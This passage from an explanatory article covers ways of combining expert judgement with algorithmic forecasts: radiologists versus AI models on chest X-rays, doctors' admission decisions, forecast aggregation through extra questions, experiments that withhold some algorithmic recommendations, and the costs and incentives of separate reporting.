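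A group passes the second step if, for every model, the covariance between its predictions and the outcome is no larger than a small number α. Let *C* be the covariance between the doctors' judgements and the outcome in that group. Alur and colleagues prove that

squared error using the doctors + 4*C*² ≤ squared error of any of the models + 2α

Suppose the models give 100 patients the same risk, and 40 of them are ill. A doctor calls 45 of the patients ill, and 30 of those are. A patient's chance of being ill is then 67% if she calls him ill and 18% if she doesn't. Using her judgement reduces the squared error from 0.24 to about 0.18. *C* is 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.45, or 0.12, so the theorem guarantees a reduction of at least 4 × 0.12², or about 0.058, which is almost exactly the actual reduction.

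Alur and colleagues applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, eight leading AI models and three radiologists. The radiologists and the models were about equally good overall at diagnosing a collapsed lung. For 148 of the patients, all eight models classified the lung as collapsed. The table converts the published percentages for this group into numbers of patients.

| | Collapsed lungs recognised (of 106) | Other patients correctly cleared (of 42) | Correct answers (of 148) |
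|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

A hospital that let the radiologists overrule the models would get almost no more answers right, and with the second radiologist it would get fewer right. Their judgements still contain information that a formula could use. In this group, the chance of a collapsed lung is 72% before anyone asks a radiologist. It rises to 79% if the first radiologist reports one and falls to 49% if that radiologist doesn't, which could be a good reason to order another test.

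The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they added skill in reading the image, not private information. Alur and colleagues' method cannot distinguish the two, though either is a reason to ask a radiologist. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the radiologists' agreement with those answers may reflect habits they share.

Emergency doctors are more likely to have private information because they can examine the patient. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. About 42% of the patients turned out to need admission. The doctors admitted 86%, and their decisions were right in 55% of cases. Admitting every patient with a risk score above 2 would have been right in 66% of cases and would have caught 97% of those who needed admission,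 compared with the doctors' 99%.

The researchers sorted the patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still helped predict who would have a bad outcome. But adding those decisions to the predictions reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 new patients, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital may therefore do better to ask doctors only about some groups. With three options for each group (admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the doctor decide), it can choose among 3⁷, or 2,187, policies.

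### Asking what other people will say

When several people report what they know, a formula also has to avoid counting their shared evidence more than once. It can help to ask each person for both a prediction and an estimate of the others' average prediction. Palley and Soll introduced this method in 2019, and *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) builds on it.

Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, show how much one such question can reveal. In a version of their example adapted to a company, three sales representatives all know that a new tax will reduce total sales by 60 units. Each also knows of a change at a different customer, and these changes are worth −20, +10 and +30 units. The representatives therefore predict changes in total sales of −80, −50 and −30. The correct answer is −60 − 20 + 10 + 30, or −40. Averaging the predictions gives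 −53, and adding them gives −160 because it counts the tax three times.

The company now asks the first representative what the second will predict. She doesn't know what the second has heard from his customer, so her best guess is −60, the effect of the tax alone. Subtracting −60 from each prediction leaves −20, +10 and +30. The company can then add up all the evidence, counting the tax once.

Frongillo and colleagues also show how to reward honest answers. The company pays the second representative according to how close his prediction is to actual sales, and the first according to how close her guess is to his prediction. She then does best by answering honestly, as long as honesty is also best for him.

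The result is purely theoretical and assumes that people understand how everyone's information is related. When people's information overlaps in more complicated ways, a company may need as many questions as it has people, and some of those questions require long chains of reasoning about others' beliefs, which most people fail at.

The extra question also identifies what people know in common with each other, not what they know in common with a model. If no model has used the new tax, it is still private information relative to the models, even though all three representatives know about it. To learn what a person knows in common with an AI, one could ask her what she expects the AI to predict. A radiologist who has seen a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50% may expect an AI that has seen the same shadow to give about 50% too. If it gives 33%, she can see that its other evidence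 makes disease less likely. This might help her avoid counting the shadow twice, but somebody would have to test it.

### Withholding some recommendations

An organisation can also let people combine the forecast with their own knowledge but change which recommendations they see. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this with 1,083 online participants, who each made hiring decisions about 25 imaginary job applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone using only the job or only the personality type could be right at most 76% of the time.

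McLaughlin and Spiess randomly assigned participants to no algorithm or to one of four. The predictive algorithm recommended whatever was right for most applicants of a given type. The complementary algorithm left engineers out of this calculation, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway. The other two were versions of these that sometimes gave no recommendation.

| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
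|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Predictive, some withheld | Reject | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Complementary, some withheld | Reject | – | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

The complementary algorithm gave worse advice about type E applicants as a whole, but better advice about the ones participants needed it for. Participants usually ignored its advice to reject an engineer.

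Withholding recommendations led to better decisions than the predictive algorithm did. The small difference between withholding and the complementary algorithm could be chance. A perfectly rational person would have done best with the last algorithm in the table, making only one mistake in 25 decisions. Without a recommendation, real participants were less consistent and tended to hire applicants for a job about as often as applicants for that job were good. If 60% of sales applicants are good, someone who hires 60% of them at random is right 52% of the time, but she would be right 60% of the time if she hired them all.

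McLaughlin and Spiess therefore recommend withholding more advice if people might follow it even when they would have been right without it, and less if they follow it mainly when they would have been wrong. Understanding the algorithm also matters. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 answered at least one question about it incorrectly, and the results were stronger among the rest.

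A real employer would find such an algorithm harder to design, because employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. McLaughlin and Spiess knew how good every applicant was and exactly what their participants knew. However, participants kept the final say over every applicant, which radiologists would lose if a hospital let the AI decide some cases alone.

### The costs of separate reporting

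Reports take time, and a person who has to fill in a form for every forecast may soon enter zero without thinking. The test with indistinguishable cases can reduce this burden by showing where her judgement has helped. But it needs many past cases with known outcomes, which a farmer who sees one monsoon a year cannot supply.

People may also misreport. A sales manager who wants plenty of stock has a reason to exaggerate her adjustment, and if she learns that the formula halves her answers, she can double them. To discourage this, the company could pay her according to how much her adjustment reduces the squared error. Suppose the model predicts 200 sales, she adds 50 and the company sells 240. The squared error falls from 1,600 to 100, so she is paid for a reduction of 1,500. If she had added 80, the squared error would have stayed at 1,600 and she would have earned nothing. The method works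 less well if she can influence sales, because she could try to make her forecast come true.

People can't always express what they know as a number. A doctor may sense that a patient looks unwell but be unable to say by how many percentage points this should change the forecast. Alur and colleagues' method can also use written notes, provided that a model can turn them into reasonably calibrated predictions. The doctor then doesn't have to give a number, but the notes still contain only what she can put into words.

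The person also gives up the final decision, and with it some of the responsibility. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can be held legally and ethically accountable, while an algorithm cannot. Under their rule, the final answer is always one that at least one person chose, whereas a formula can produce an answer nobody chose.

A formula can also mishandle rare facts. If a manager's past adjustments were usually twice as large as they should have been, the formula will learn to halve them. When she then reports that a product's only customer has closed and that sales will fall from 200 to zero, it will forecast 100. A company that uses such a formula should let managers override it in cases like this.
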